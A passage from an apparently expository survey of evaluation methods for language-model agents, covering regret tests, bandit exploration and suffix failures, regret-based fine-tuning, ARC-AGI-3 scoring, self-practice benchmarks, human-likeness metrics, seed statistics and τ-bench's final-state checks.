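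The regression test fits a straight line to the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of the round number. If regret grows like $t^\beta$, the line has slope $\beta$, which is 0.5 for square-root growth and 1 for linear growth. A fitted slope below 1 counts as evidence of sublinear regret. The longest runs had 500 rounds and produced these slopes:

| Losses | GPT-4o | FTRL | FTPL |
|---|---|---|---|
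| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Sine trend | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

All of GPT-4o's slopes are below 1, but on random losses they are well above those of the algorithms. Doubling the length of the run multiplies regret by 1.8 at a slope of 0.85 and by 1.4 at a slope of 0.52. On the sine losses, GPT-4o narrowly missed the usual threshold on the trend test ($p$ = 0.09).

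There is a more basic problem with both tests. Suppose an agent's regret after $t$ rounds is $ct + d$, with $c$ and $d$ positive. This is linear growth, but the average regret is $c + d/t$, which falls at every step. Over 25 rounds the trend test would therefore give the lowest possible value of $p$, about 6 in 100 million. The regression test fails too, because the slope of the logarithmic curve at round $t$ is

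$$\frac{ct}{ct + d}$$

and this is always below 1. With a regret of $0.5t + 5$, the fitted slope over 500 rounds is about 0.84, almost the same as GPT-4o's on uniform losses.

So an agent that makes a few large mistakes at the start and then loses half a point per round indefinitely would pass both tests. A slope of 0.85 therefore can't show whether GPT-4o's regret was linear. Comparing the two halves of a run would be more informative. Under square-root growth, the second half adds only 41% as much regret as the first, whereas with a regret of $0.5t + 5$ over 500 rounds, it adds 96% as much.

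The tests also have smaller weaknesses. The formula for $p$ treats the steps as independent, but the averages for neighbouring rounds share nearly all their data. When regret is negative, it has no logarithm, so Park and colleagues enter −10 instead, which can tilt the fitted line in either direction.

Park and colleagues also don't always apply the tests strictly. In one set of 25-round runs, the losses flipped abruptly a few times and the model received feedback only on the action drawn. They count GPT-4's regret in these runs as sublinear, although the trend test gave $p$ = 0.42.

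### Losses that defeated GPT-4

GPT-4 had low regret on a textbook sequence that gives follow-the-leader high regret, because it predicted how losses of 10 and 0 would alternate between two actions. Park and colleagues then made the pattern noisier. In round $t$ one action lost a random amount between 9 and 10 and the other lost $25/t$ (or 10, if that was smaller), and the actions swapped roles every round. An agent that tossed a coin each time would have only a few points of regret after 100 rounds, because each fixed action is also wrong half the time. Regret grows steadily only if an agent does worse than the coin. In 20 runs each with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither test rejected linear growth for either model.

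In another sequence, an adversary used the model's probabilities to set each round's losses, assigning 10 to the more probable action and 0 to the other. An agent that put 80% on one action in every round would accumulate an average of at least 3 regret per round. FTRL avoids this by keeping its probabilities nearly equal. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed here as well. The failures suggest that GPT-4 did well elsewhere by predicting the next loss, and that it hedged too little when prediction was impossible.

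Regret also depended on how the experimenters presented the history. In one 500-round sequence, the losses alternated for the first 100 or 200 rounds, then action 1 always lost 10 and action 2 lost nothing. GPT-4 achieved negative regret when given the full history, but had much more regret than FTRL and FTPL when given only the total loss of each action. After 100 alternating rounds both totals are 500, so the summary hides the alternating pattern. The 500-round slopes in the table also come from runs with summarised history. Park and colleagues summarised it to save money, since the cost of resending the whole history grows with the square of the number of rounds. The summaries may have made GPT-4o look worse than it was.

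### Exploring when only one result is visible

An agent in a bandit problem must sometimes try options that look worse, or it will learn nothing more about them. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on such problems in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* In the main problem, the model chose among five buttons 100 times. One button paid out 60% of the time and the other four 40%. The 32 prompts differed in whether they hinted at the need to explore, summarised earlier results or asked for written reasoning, among other things.

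Rewards alone couldn't separate good prompts from bad ones. Pressing the best button every time earns 60 on average and pressing a wrong one earns 40, but luck typically shifts a single total by about 5. The experimenters could afford only ten runs for most GPT-4 prompts, so they looked for behaviour that would reduce rewards in a longer run, even if it had not yet reduced them much.

Their main measure is the suffix failure. A run has a suffix failure at round $t$ if the agent never chooses the best option from that round to the end. The suffix failure frequency is the share of runs with such a failure, usually with $t$ set at the halfway point. The agent can't recover by itself because it no longer collects evidence about the option it has abandoned.

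An agent that presses buttons at random will almost never have a suffix failure, so a second measure is needed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues multiply the share of presses that went to the least-used button by the number of buttons. The result is 1 if the agent used all buttons equally, and it should fall as the agent stops pressing the bad ones.

| Agent, 100 rounds | Median reward (0 = always wrong, 1 = always best) | Suffix failures | Evenness |
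|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, replies with probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 |

The first three rows are standard algorithms. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each option's average reward, larger for options it has rarely tried, and picks the highest total. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff rate for each option, given the results so far, and picks the highest. The greedy algorithm tries each option once and then always picks the one with the best average.

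With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than UCB or Thompson sampling. Yet in half of its runs it never pressed the best button during the last 50 rounds. In some runs it found the best button quickly and kept pressing it, while in the others it hardly ever pressed it. When the experimenters extended the game to 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs had suffix failures, and GPT-4's average reward fell well below that of both algorithms. Comparing only rewards after 100 rounds would have ranked the agents wrongly.

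Asking for probabilities removed the suffix failures, but GPT-4 then kept spreading its presses over all five buttons. The only prompt that avoided both problems combined a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average and a request for reasoning. In a longer check of 40 runs with 200 rounds each, this prompt led to suffix failures in 3% of runs, compared with 12% when the model received the raw history instead of the summary.

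Summaries helped here because each button has a fixed payoff rate, so the counts and averages contain everything the agent needs. They hurt in the alternating sequence because they omit the order of the losses, which matters there. Using a scaffold that condenses an agent's history therefore involves an assumption about the environment, and a tester should report that assumption along with the score.

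Park and colleagues tried another remedy on the same five-button problem, dividing each observed loss by the model's probability of choosing that action. The pricing audit applies the same correction to sales. With this change, GPT-4o's suffix failures fell from 20% of runs to none. As with the successful prompt, a program outside the model does some of the statistical calculations.

### Greedy choices and misleading names

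In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) investigated why Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, explore poorly. They tested the models on 64 problems, each with ten buttons and 50 rounds. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the two larger ones tried 6.5 of the ten buttons on average and the smallest tried four. When they didn't, all three tried about a quarter of the buttons. The models rarely tried a new button after the first ten rounds, and settled on the best of the few they had tried. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried fewer than half.

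When the experimenters gave the smallest model a history in which one action appeared repeatedly, it chose that action up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues attribute this repetition to pre-training, in which a model learns to continue the text it has been given.

They also measured what they call the knowing-doing gap. The models' written reasoning was correct in 87% of cases, but in 64% of those cases the model then picked the greedy action. An evaluator who graded only the reasoning would miss this failure. Training the models on rewards increased exploration and narrowed the gap, though they still explored less well than they could have.

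The names of the options can also discourage exploration. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) compares runs in which the names point towards the best option with runs in which they point away from it, and reports normalised regret after nine turns. In an abstract bandit problem with three options, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had a regret of 0.00 with helpful names and 0.79 with misleading ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had regrets of 0.13 and 0.27.

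The number of options tried explains much of the difference. In the version with five options and misleading names, Qwen3-32B tried only 1.1 options on average, so it rarely got evidence that could have corrected its first choice, and its regret was 0.97. Gemini tried 2.67 options and had a regret of 0.60. On a three-option problem about clothing, OLMo-3.1-32B tried exactly one option in every run, and its regret was 1.00 with misleading names and 0.00 with helpful ones.

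Using the names is not a mistake in itself, because names in real tasks usually carry information, and an agent that ignored them would waste time on obviously bad options. Nine turns is also a short run. But a sensible agent that got poor rewards from a promising name would soon try something else, and two of these three models mostly did not.

These results show that some models still committed prematurely in 2026. They are weak evidence about frontier reasoning models, because researchers mostly run bandit experiments on small or inexpensive models. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to improve exploration without training, still tests its method on Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B and uses suffix failures as one of its measures. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the best current agents can explore well, at least with a scaffold that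 preserves their reasoning. But that benchmark doesn't measure regret, and its games give clearer feedback than a button that produces a reward 60% of the time.

### Training on low-regret runs

Regret can also serve as a training signal. In their 2024 experiments, Park and colleagues trained small neural networks to minimise regret directly. The networks achieved sublinear regret on the two sequences where GPT-4 had failed to. But their inputs and outputs were only numbers, and the method doesn't transfer easily to a model that reasons in words before it acts.

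Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, propose a simpler procedure called Iterative Regret-Minimization Fine-Tuning (Iterative RMFT). The trainer gives the model many decision problems and has it produce several complete runs of each, including its reasoning. The trainer knows the true rewards, so it can compute the regret of each run. It keeps the few runs with the lowest regret on each problem and trains the model to imitate them. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. The model needs no expert algorithm to copy and receives no information about the true rewards when it is tested.

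For GPT-4o mini, the researchers presented the problems as short stories. In one, a software company chooses between a subscription, a one-time purchase and a free basic version. The researchers drew the rewards at random, independently of the story, so the model could not learn to guess the answer from the text.

The table gives the average regret on problems where the model sees the rewards of all three actions. The test runs were longer than the training runs, with 50 rounds instead of 25 for Gemma and 25 instead of 15 for GPT-4o mini.

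| Model and losses | Before training | After training | FTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it, uniform | 28.5 | 12.1 | 38.9 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it, Gaussian | 20.6 | 20.5 | 28.0 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it, sine trend | 18.0 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, uniform | 22.3 | 17.1 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gaussian | 27.4 | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, sine trend | 11.2 | 9.8 | 11.3 |

The gains are large on uniform losses and small or absent on Gaussian ones. Training also made very bad runs less extreme. The regret of Gemma's worst run on uniform losses fell from 227 to 122.

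The evidence from bandit problems is weaker. Park and colleagues compared the distributions of final regret before and after training with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. The test gave $p$ = 0.28 for both Gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen3-8B and 0.089 for GPT-4o mini, so none of the differences is significant at the 5% level. In bandits with drifting rewards, GPT-4o mini's rate of suffix failures near the end of the run fell after training from 32% to 18% with five options but rose from 18% to 22% with three.

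Some changes after training are visible in the models' reasoning. In one run, traditional print advertising had just earned a high reward of 8.39. The untrained GPT-4o mini's reasoning described this as slightly below an earlier perfect score, and the model cut the option's probability from 0.79 to 0.74. The trained model raised it from 0.94 to 0.96.

Park and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified case, imitating the best runs produces follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), a known no-regret algorithm. A small network receives the rewards so far and is trained to match the policy that turns out to be best over the whole run. Because it has no access to future rewards, the closest it can get is to favour whichever action is ahead, by an amount that reflects how much could still change.

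This proof assumes that the agent sees every action's reward. In a bandit problem, selecting the runs with the lowest regret could teach the model to commit to one option too early. An agent that picks one of three options at random and never tries another will pick the best one in about a third of its runs. Those runs have zero regret, less than any run with exploration, so a trainer that keeps only the best runs will keep them. In the bandits with fixed payoff rates, suffix failures early in the run became rarer after training, so the selection evidently taught more than early commitment. But another group did find this problem with different training methods.

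### Low regret through early commitment

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on bandit problems with 50 rounds and tested them on 64 problems with 300 rounds. They compared several training signals. One version of the model received the ordinary bandit rewards. Another received a reward based on regret, from 1 for the best option down to 0 for the worst. A third earned a point whenever it chose the same option as the UCB algorithm. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model on problems with five options.

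| Agent | Average reward | Best option chosen | Suffix failures at round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained on bandit rewards | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Trained on regret | 1.01 | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

All three trained versions earned more than the untrained model, and the one trained to match UCB slightly outperformed UCB. But training also introduced suffix failures, which the untrained model never had. The UCB imitator had them in six of 64 runs (9.4%) and UCB in three (4.7%), a difference that may be chance. The difference between the imitator's six and the untrained model's zero is less likely to be chance.

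The imitator's written reasoning shows how it came to beat its teacher. UCB scores option $a$ by its average reward $Q(a)$ plus a bonus that depends on the round $t$ and on $N(a)$, the number of times it has tried that option:

$$Q(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

In 98% of its explanations, the trained model mentioned a slightly different formula:

$$Q(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln (N(a)+1)}{N(a)}}$$

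Suppose an agent has tried an option twice and $C$ is 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues used. UCB's bonus for that option is 0.54 in round 10 and grows to 0.84 by round 300, so the algorithm will eventually try it again. In the model's version the bonus is 0.37 in both rounds, so an option that falls behind after two unlucky results isn't tried again. The model also made frequent arithmetic errors, and when it departed from its own formula it chose the greedy option more than 86% of the time.

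Chen and colleagues attribute the drift to the training signal. Late in a run, UCB has tried every option often enough that it nearly always picks the one with the best average. A model rewarded for matching UCB can therefore earn most of the reward by being greedy. It loses reward only in the early rounds, when UCB explores, and those rounds are a small part of the data.

Whether early commitment is a fault depends on how long the agent will run. In an invented example, a careful agent explores thoroughly and finishes every run with a regret of 20. A hasty agent finishes 95% of its runs with a regret of 10, but in the other 5% it settles on a bad option at the start and loses 0.2 every round. After 300 rounds the hasty agent's average regret is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 12.5, so it looks clearly better. The two agents are level after 1,050 rounds. After 3,000 rounds the hasty agent's average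 regret is 39.5, nearly twice the careful agent's, and the increase since round 300 comes from the 5% of runs that settled on a bad option.

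## Reinforcement learning environments and the rewards agents collect

In a bandit problem, a bad choice affects only that round's reward, and the agent has the same options in the next round. In most games and jobs, an action also changes what the agent can do next. For example, a shop that spends its money on the wrong stock can't buy the right stock a week later. Reinforcement learning deals with such environments. Testers score a policy by its return, the total reward from a run, so they don't need to know what the unused actions would have earned.

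### Return, discounting and scaled scores

The return of a single run is partly luck, so testers average many runs to estimate the expected return. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, write it for a policy $\pi$ and a run of $T$ steps as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and a lower value makes later rewards count less. This choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent earns 10 in its tenth step and another earns 4 in its first. Without discounting, the first agent is well ahead. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its reward is worth only about 3.9, and the second agent wins.

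A learning curve plots an agent's return against the amount of experience it has had. An agent is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given return.

The formula that gave the parcel agent a score of one third also puts returns from different games on a common scale:

$$\text{scaled score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{baseline}}{\text{expert} - \text{baseline}}$$

*What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to agents that have ten hours to train a small language model. The untrained model averaged 5.44% on three tests, and the developer's finished version averaged 62.83%. The Claude Code agent reached 33.34% with Opus 4.6, which closed 48.6% of the gap, and it closed 47.1% with GLM-5.2.

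Lim and colleagues average the scores on the three tests before rescaling. Rescaling each test before averaging gives 40.9% for Opus 4.6 and 41.2% for GLM-5.2, which reverses their order. The mathematics test GSM8K counts most in the published figure because it has the widest gap between the two reference models, and Opus 4.6 did better on it than GLM-5.2.

### Ability, adaptation and training

Suppose two agents play nine rounds of a game. One earns 5 in every round, while the other earns 1 in the first, 2 in the second and so on up to 9. Both have a return of 45, but the second is the better choice for round ten. It may have improved by using the record of earlier rounds, without any change to the model's weights. In that case, it formally followed a single policy throughout, because a policy chooses actions based on everything the agent has seen so far.

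The total of 45 therefore combines how well an agent plays with how fast it adapts within a run, which the round-by-round scores show separately. Neither shows how much training contributed. Measuring that requires testing the model before and after training in environments it wasn't trained on.

Zhang and colleagues trained an open model on examples of optimal play, then tested it on new tasks with a few demonstrations in the prompt. In long tasks where the agent could see the full state, training roughly halved the model's shortfall from the optimal policy, compared with using the same prompts without training. The new tasks came from the same family as the training tasks, so this is evidence of generalisation only within that family.

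### When regret and return rank agents alike

Zhang and colleagues call that shortfall the optimality gap. It is a form of regret:

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = J^* - J(\pi)$$

Here $J^*$ is the highest expected return that any policy could achieve. In a fixed environment it is the same for every agent, so the agent with the higher return has the lower regret. If the best possible return is 50, agents that earn 45 and 30 have regrets of 5 and 20.

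Regret is still useful because it shows how much room is left for improvement, and an evaluator can ask where the loss arose. Lim and colleagues split the gap into a part due to the agent's strategy (its choice of training method, data source and stages) and a part due to how well it carried that strategy out. In 1,338 recorded runs, agents changed strategy between consecutive training attempts only 74 times out of 3,557, which closely resembles the early commitment that researchers found in bandit problems. Their first choice depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually retrained all the model's parameters, while Codex CLI usually trained a small add-on. When the experimenters told an agent to switch strategy halfway through, it scored up to 17.44 points higher than when it continued uninterrupted.

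Lim and colleagues' other results cast doubt on their conclusion that execution leaves little room for improvement. They gave the Opus 4.6 agent a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent that reviewed its work. The agent adopted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy, yet its average score rose from 33.34% to 48.55%. Poor execution had apparently lowered its average by at least 15 percentage points. Nobody knows the best achievable score in this environment, so nobody can calculate exactly how much of the agent's shortfall comes from execution and how much from strategy.

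Regret and return rank agents the same way even in an environment that changes over time, provided that every agent faces the same sequence of changes, because the comparator then earns the same total for each agent. They can rank agents differently when conditions differ between agents. Suppose one agent runs a shop in a busy month, when the best plan would have earned 100, and earns 80. Another runs it in a quiet month, when the best plan would have earned 60, and earns 55. The first agent has the higher return but also the higher regret, 20 against 5.

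Return and regret can also rank agents differently when the environment reacts to the agent's moves. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperated earned 30 and one that always defected earned 14, but the cooperator had the higher external regret because the opponent's recorded moves differed between the two runs. The formula above instead uses the total the best policy would earn if it played from the start and the opponent responded to it. That total was 32, so the cooperator's regret was 2 and the defector's was 18, which ranks the agents the same way as their returns.

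### Games that the agent has never seen

Games are convenient reinforcement learning environments because a program can keep the score. *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that BALROG and TextArena, two suites for language model agents, mainly measure either progress through a game or skill ratings. Progress has a fixed scale, but a rating depends on the opponents, so a rated contest has no fixed $J^*$. In the Elo system used in chess, a lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64%, and a player's rating can fall because stronger players join, even if its own play stays the same.

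ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly an agent adapts. As the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3*, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use a few keys or click on a cell. It has to discover both the rules and the goal. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

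An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person on a level gets 25% for that level, and one that never finishes it gets zero. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game level 1 counts for 1/15 of the score and level 5 for 5/15. Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions on every level. An agent that takes 10, 10, 20 and 20 actions and then fails the last level scores (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or about 32%.

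Like a discounted return, the score is lower when the agent succeeds later. But it counts only actions, so reasoning longer between moves doesn't lower it.

The human baseline is roughly the median among people who finished the level. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game if at least two of them completed it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people solved each one, and a typical person might well fail some of them.

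To save money, the testers stop an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The foundation considers the effect negligible, since finishing that slowly would earn at most 4% on the level. The loss on that level is small, but the levels come in order. If stopping ends the game, the rule penalises agents that learn slowly at first and play well afterwards. An agent that takes 60 actions to work out level 1 and would then match the human baseline on the other four scores zero instead of about 94%.

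The foundation publishes 25 of the games and keeps two sets of 55 private. It doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress, and it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. In an early trial, it hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games. With one of these scaffolds, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at 0% on a different one. So a score of 100% on the public games, like the one ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists for a system named Tycho, is weak evidence of how well a system would handle unfamiliar games.

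In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50% on a private set. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports much higher scores from the results released on 4 December:

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

As in the tests of GPT-6 Astra, the standard scaffold keeps only the model's notes, while the provider adapter preserves its reasoning. The adapter also condenses long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The choice of scaffold affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard scaffold at maximum effort. News reports had compared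 its best adapter score with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard scaffold, which is not a reliable comparison of the two models.

The standard column may partly measure a model's skill at writing notes to itself. A company that deploys an agent can usually preserve the agent's reasoning, so the adapter column is closer to the performance the company would get.

Testing a model at a higher effort setting can also cost less. On the standard scaffold, ARC Prize paid $48,090 to test GPT-6 Astra at medium effort. The test at maximum effort cost $26,098 because the model finished the games in fewer actions.

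Entrants in ARC Prize's competition work under tighter limits. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that ran a compressed open model on one graphics processor for nine hours and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then records in files which guesses it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. During the test, it learns only through these files and the model's context. But Frieder designed the system for this benchmark, and one submission used weights from earlier reinforcement learning. Its score therefore reflects preparation as well as adaptation and isn't comparable with those of the general-purpose models in the table.

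### Learning from one's own play

ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent on its first encounter with a game. *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether practice makes an agent better at later games, using seven text games that include Minesweeper, Tetris and Snake. The agent plays 30 practice episodes under lenient rules. It also plays three test episodes before practice begins and after every third practice episode, under stricter rules and with different random seeds. In Minesweeper, for instance, the agent has two extra lives in practice, but the first mine ends a test episode. The test episodes never enter its memory.

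The agent doesn't see the official rewards during practice. It scores its own moves and carries forward either the raw history with these scores or a summary that it writes. If $y(x)$ is the test score after $x$ practice episodes, Shi and colleagues measure improvement as the area above the starting score:

$$\text{AUC}^+ = \int_0^{30} \max\bigl(0,\; y(x) - y(0)\bigr)\,dx$$

When summaries replaced raw history, GPT-5.5's area rose from 0.47 to 16.84 on a chess-like puzzle but fell from 548.5 to 33.2 on Plants vs. Zombies. Shi and colleagues suggest that summaries work when experience can be reduced to a general rule, such as keeping the surface flat in Tetris, and fail when exact positions matter. This is plausible, and bandit experiments also found that summaries help only if they keep the information the task needs. But the evidence is thin. Across 49 pairs of model and game, summaries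 did better in 25, raw history did better in 21, and three were ties. The clearest split was five to one in Tetris, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

The measure adds up results above the starting score and ignores those below it, so an agent that learns nothing will still tend to get a positive area through luck. On Nullify, a number puzzle, GPT-4.1's scores with raw history are consistent with solving one puzzle in 33 test episodes. Its area was 1.0, the same as that of GPT-5.5, which solved about 18 of 33.

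A further problem is that the starting score is based on only three episodes. On the chess-like puzzle, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an area of zero and a best score of 0.524 with summaries, so it must have started at 0.524. With raw history, it had an area of 12.28 and a best score of 0.742, which is possible only if it started at about 0.31 or lower. The agent had no experience to reuse when it started in either condition. Raw history still looks better here, since its average test score was also higher (0.547 against 0.208), but part of the difference in area comes from chance differences in starting score.

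Shi and colleagues also trained the weights of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on its own practice. Over 19 updates, its score on a game of trust against various opponents rose from 0 to as high as 30. Its score on Plants vs. Zombies dropped from 23 to 6 after the first update and stayed there. Its scores on three other games stayed at zero. An average over all seven games would not have shown that the model improved at one game and got worse at another.

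Agents may fail to learn because they misjudge their own moves. On the chess-like puzzle, they agreed with the official scoring about whether a move had earned anything in only 49.6% of cases. But across all games, the accuracy of an agent's judgements had almost no correlation (−0.01) with its improvement at the next test. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that accurate judgement is not enough for learning. The weak correlation may also reflect the small tests, because the difference between two averages of three episodes is mostly noise, which pulls any correlation towards zero.

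### Does the agent play like a person?

A return doesn't show whether an agent behaves like a person, which matters to anyone who wants to use agents as stand-ins for people. Cao and colleagues turned 25 psychological tasks into interactive environments. For each task, they trained a small neural network on the choices of more than 500 people to predict what a person would do next. They then had language model agents do the tasks and recorded the probability the network assigned to each choice. The score is the average log probability, rescaled so that 0 matches random choice and 1 matches real people.

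On average, agents scored 0.664 without any memory of earlier rounds and 0.885 with some form of memory. Most of this gain has little to do with resembling people. Suppose people choose option A 70% of the time. An agent that does the same has an average log probability of

$$0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.61$$

while an agent that always chooses A gets $\ln 0.7 \approx -0.36$, which is better. The measure rewards agents for being predictable. Cao and colleagues checked this with two models that reveal their choice probabilities, and found that greater predictability explained 76% to 95% of the gain for three of the four types of memory.

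In one task, the player has to notice when a symbol matches one shown several steps earlier. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna answered "no match" on 96.3% of trials and was no more accurate than chance, yet its human-likeness score was 1.101. With its full history, its accuracy rose to 77.5%, but its human-likeness score fell to 0.975. Accuracy and human-likeness tended to rise together across the 17 tasks with a correct answer (an average rank correlation of 0.43), but the exceptions are large enough that neither measure can replace the other.

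The Kullback–Leibler divergence avoids the problem because it compares all of the agent's choice probabilities with the network's. It is zero for the agent that chooses A 70% of the time and 0.36 for the one that always chooses A. But a tester can calculate it only if the provider reveals the model's probabilities.

An agent can match people well on single choices and still behave oddly over a whole run. In a game with two doors, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 1.249 but repeated its previous first choice 95.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% for simulated people. Such an agent also reaches situations that few people encountered, where the network's predictions are guesses.

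### Few runs and skewed scores

Reinforcement learning researchers have long struggled with results that depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws in a run. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that many published comparisons rested on too few runs. They recommended reporting interval estimates and replacing the mean and median with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores.

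Eight runs with scores of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 44 have a mean of 7, although seven of them scored 3 or less. The interquartile mean drops the two lowest and the two highest scores and averages 1, 2, 2 and 3, which gives 2. The median is also 2 here, but it uses only the two scores in the middle, so it tends to vary more from one set of runs to the next.

The interquartile mean is a poor choice when rare failures matter. If 5% of an agent's runs get stuck on a bad option, as in some bandit experiments, those runs usually fall in the lowest-scoring quarter, which the measure discards. The agent's score would then be the same however much it lost in those runs.

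To make a bootstrap interval, a program draws at random from the existing runs, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It calculates the new set's score, repeats the whole process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Agarwal and colleagues recommended drawing separately within each task. With only three runs, the average of a new set can never fall outside the range of the three scores, and about one set in nine consists of a single run repeated three times. The resulting interval is usually too narrow.

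Recent work on language model agents follows this advice only in part. Cao and colleagues use five seeds per task and report bootstrap intervals, but they resample the tasks and not the runs. Their intervals therefore show more about whether a result would hold for other tasks of this kind than about how much one agent varies on the same task. *S³Gym* reports no intervals in its main results. Lim and colleagues give the mean and standard deviation of three runs. On the programming test HumanEval, GLM-5.2 averaged 44.5% and Opus 4.6 averaged 32.0%, with standard deviations of about 10 points each. The standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so the 12.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. Lim and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 for their main experiments because some newer models varied more between runs or trained on the test questions, so the spread among current agents is probably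 wider. None of the three papers uses interquartile means for its main results.

Cost explains some of this. A single test of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $48,000, which discourages repeats. But a tester can estimate the uncertainty roughly from one run by treating the games as a sample. In the December table, the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard scaffold is 10.9 points. If those scores come from 55 games, the standard error of the gap could be as large as 8 points in the worst case, where each game scores either 0 or 1 and the two models' results are unrelated. Comparing the models game by game would probably give a smaller error at no extra cost.

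## Task benchmarks that check the state an agent leaves behind

Unlike a computer game, a task such as issuing a refund or changing a flight has no built-in score. To test an agent on such a task, somebody has to write down beforehand what should be true when it is finished. In a final-state check, the tester runs the agent and compares the environment at the end with that required state. The same check works for every run, however differently the conversations go. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to customer service, and several later benchmarks use a similar design.

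### The parts of τ-bench

The benchmark has two domains, an online shop and an airline. Each has a database that neither the agent nor the customer can see directly. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent reads and changes these records through tools, such as one that returns items from a delivered order. The same call on the same database always has the same effect.

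The agent also receives a manual of company rules, some of which the tools enforce. For example, an agent that tries to use a card missing from the customer's profile gets an error message. The agent must apply other rules itself. The airline's free baggage allowance varies with membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

GPT-4 plays the customer, using a prompt that describes who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for. The agent can't see this prompt, and GPT-4 can see the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. The customer's wording varies from run to run, and a run ends when GPT-4 sends a stop signal.

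The score of a run is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

An agent passes only if two factors both equal 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the required one, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires, and 0 otherwise.

This scoring works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If the customer's prompt didn't specify a payment method, the customer might pick a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next, and one of two good runs would be scored as a failure. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote a prompt, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on it, read the trajectory and tightened the wording, and repeated this until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined those the agent rarely or never passed.

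### One return, from request to score

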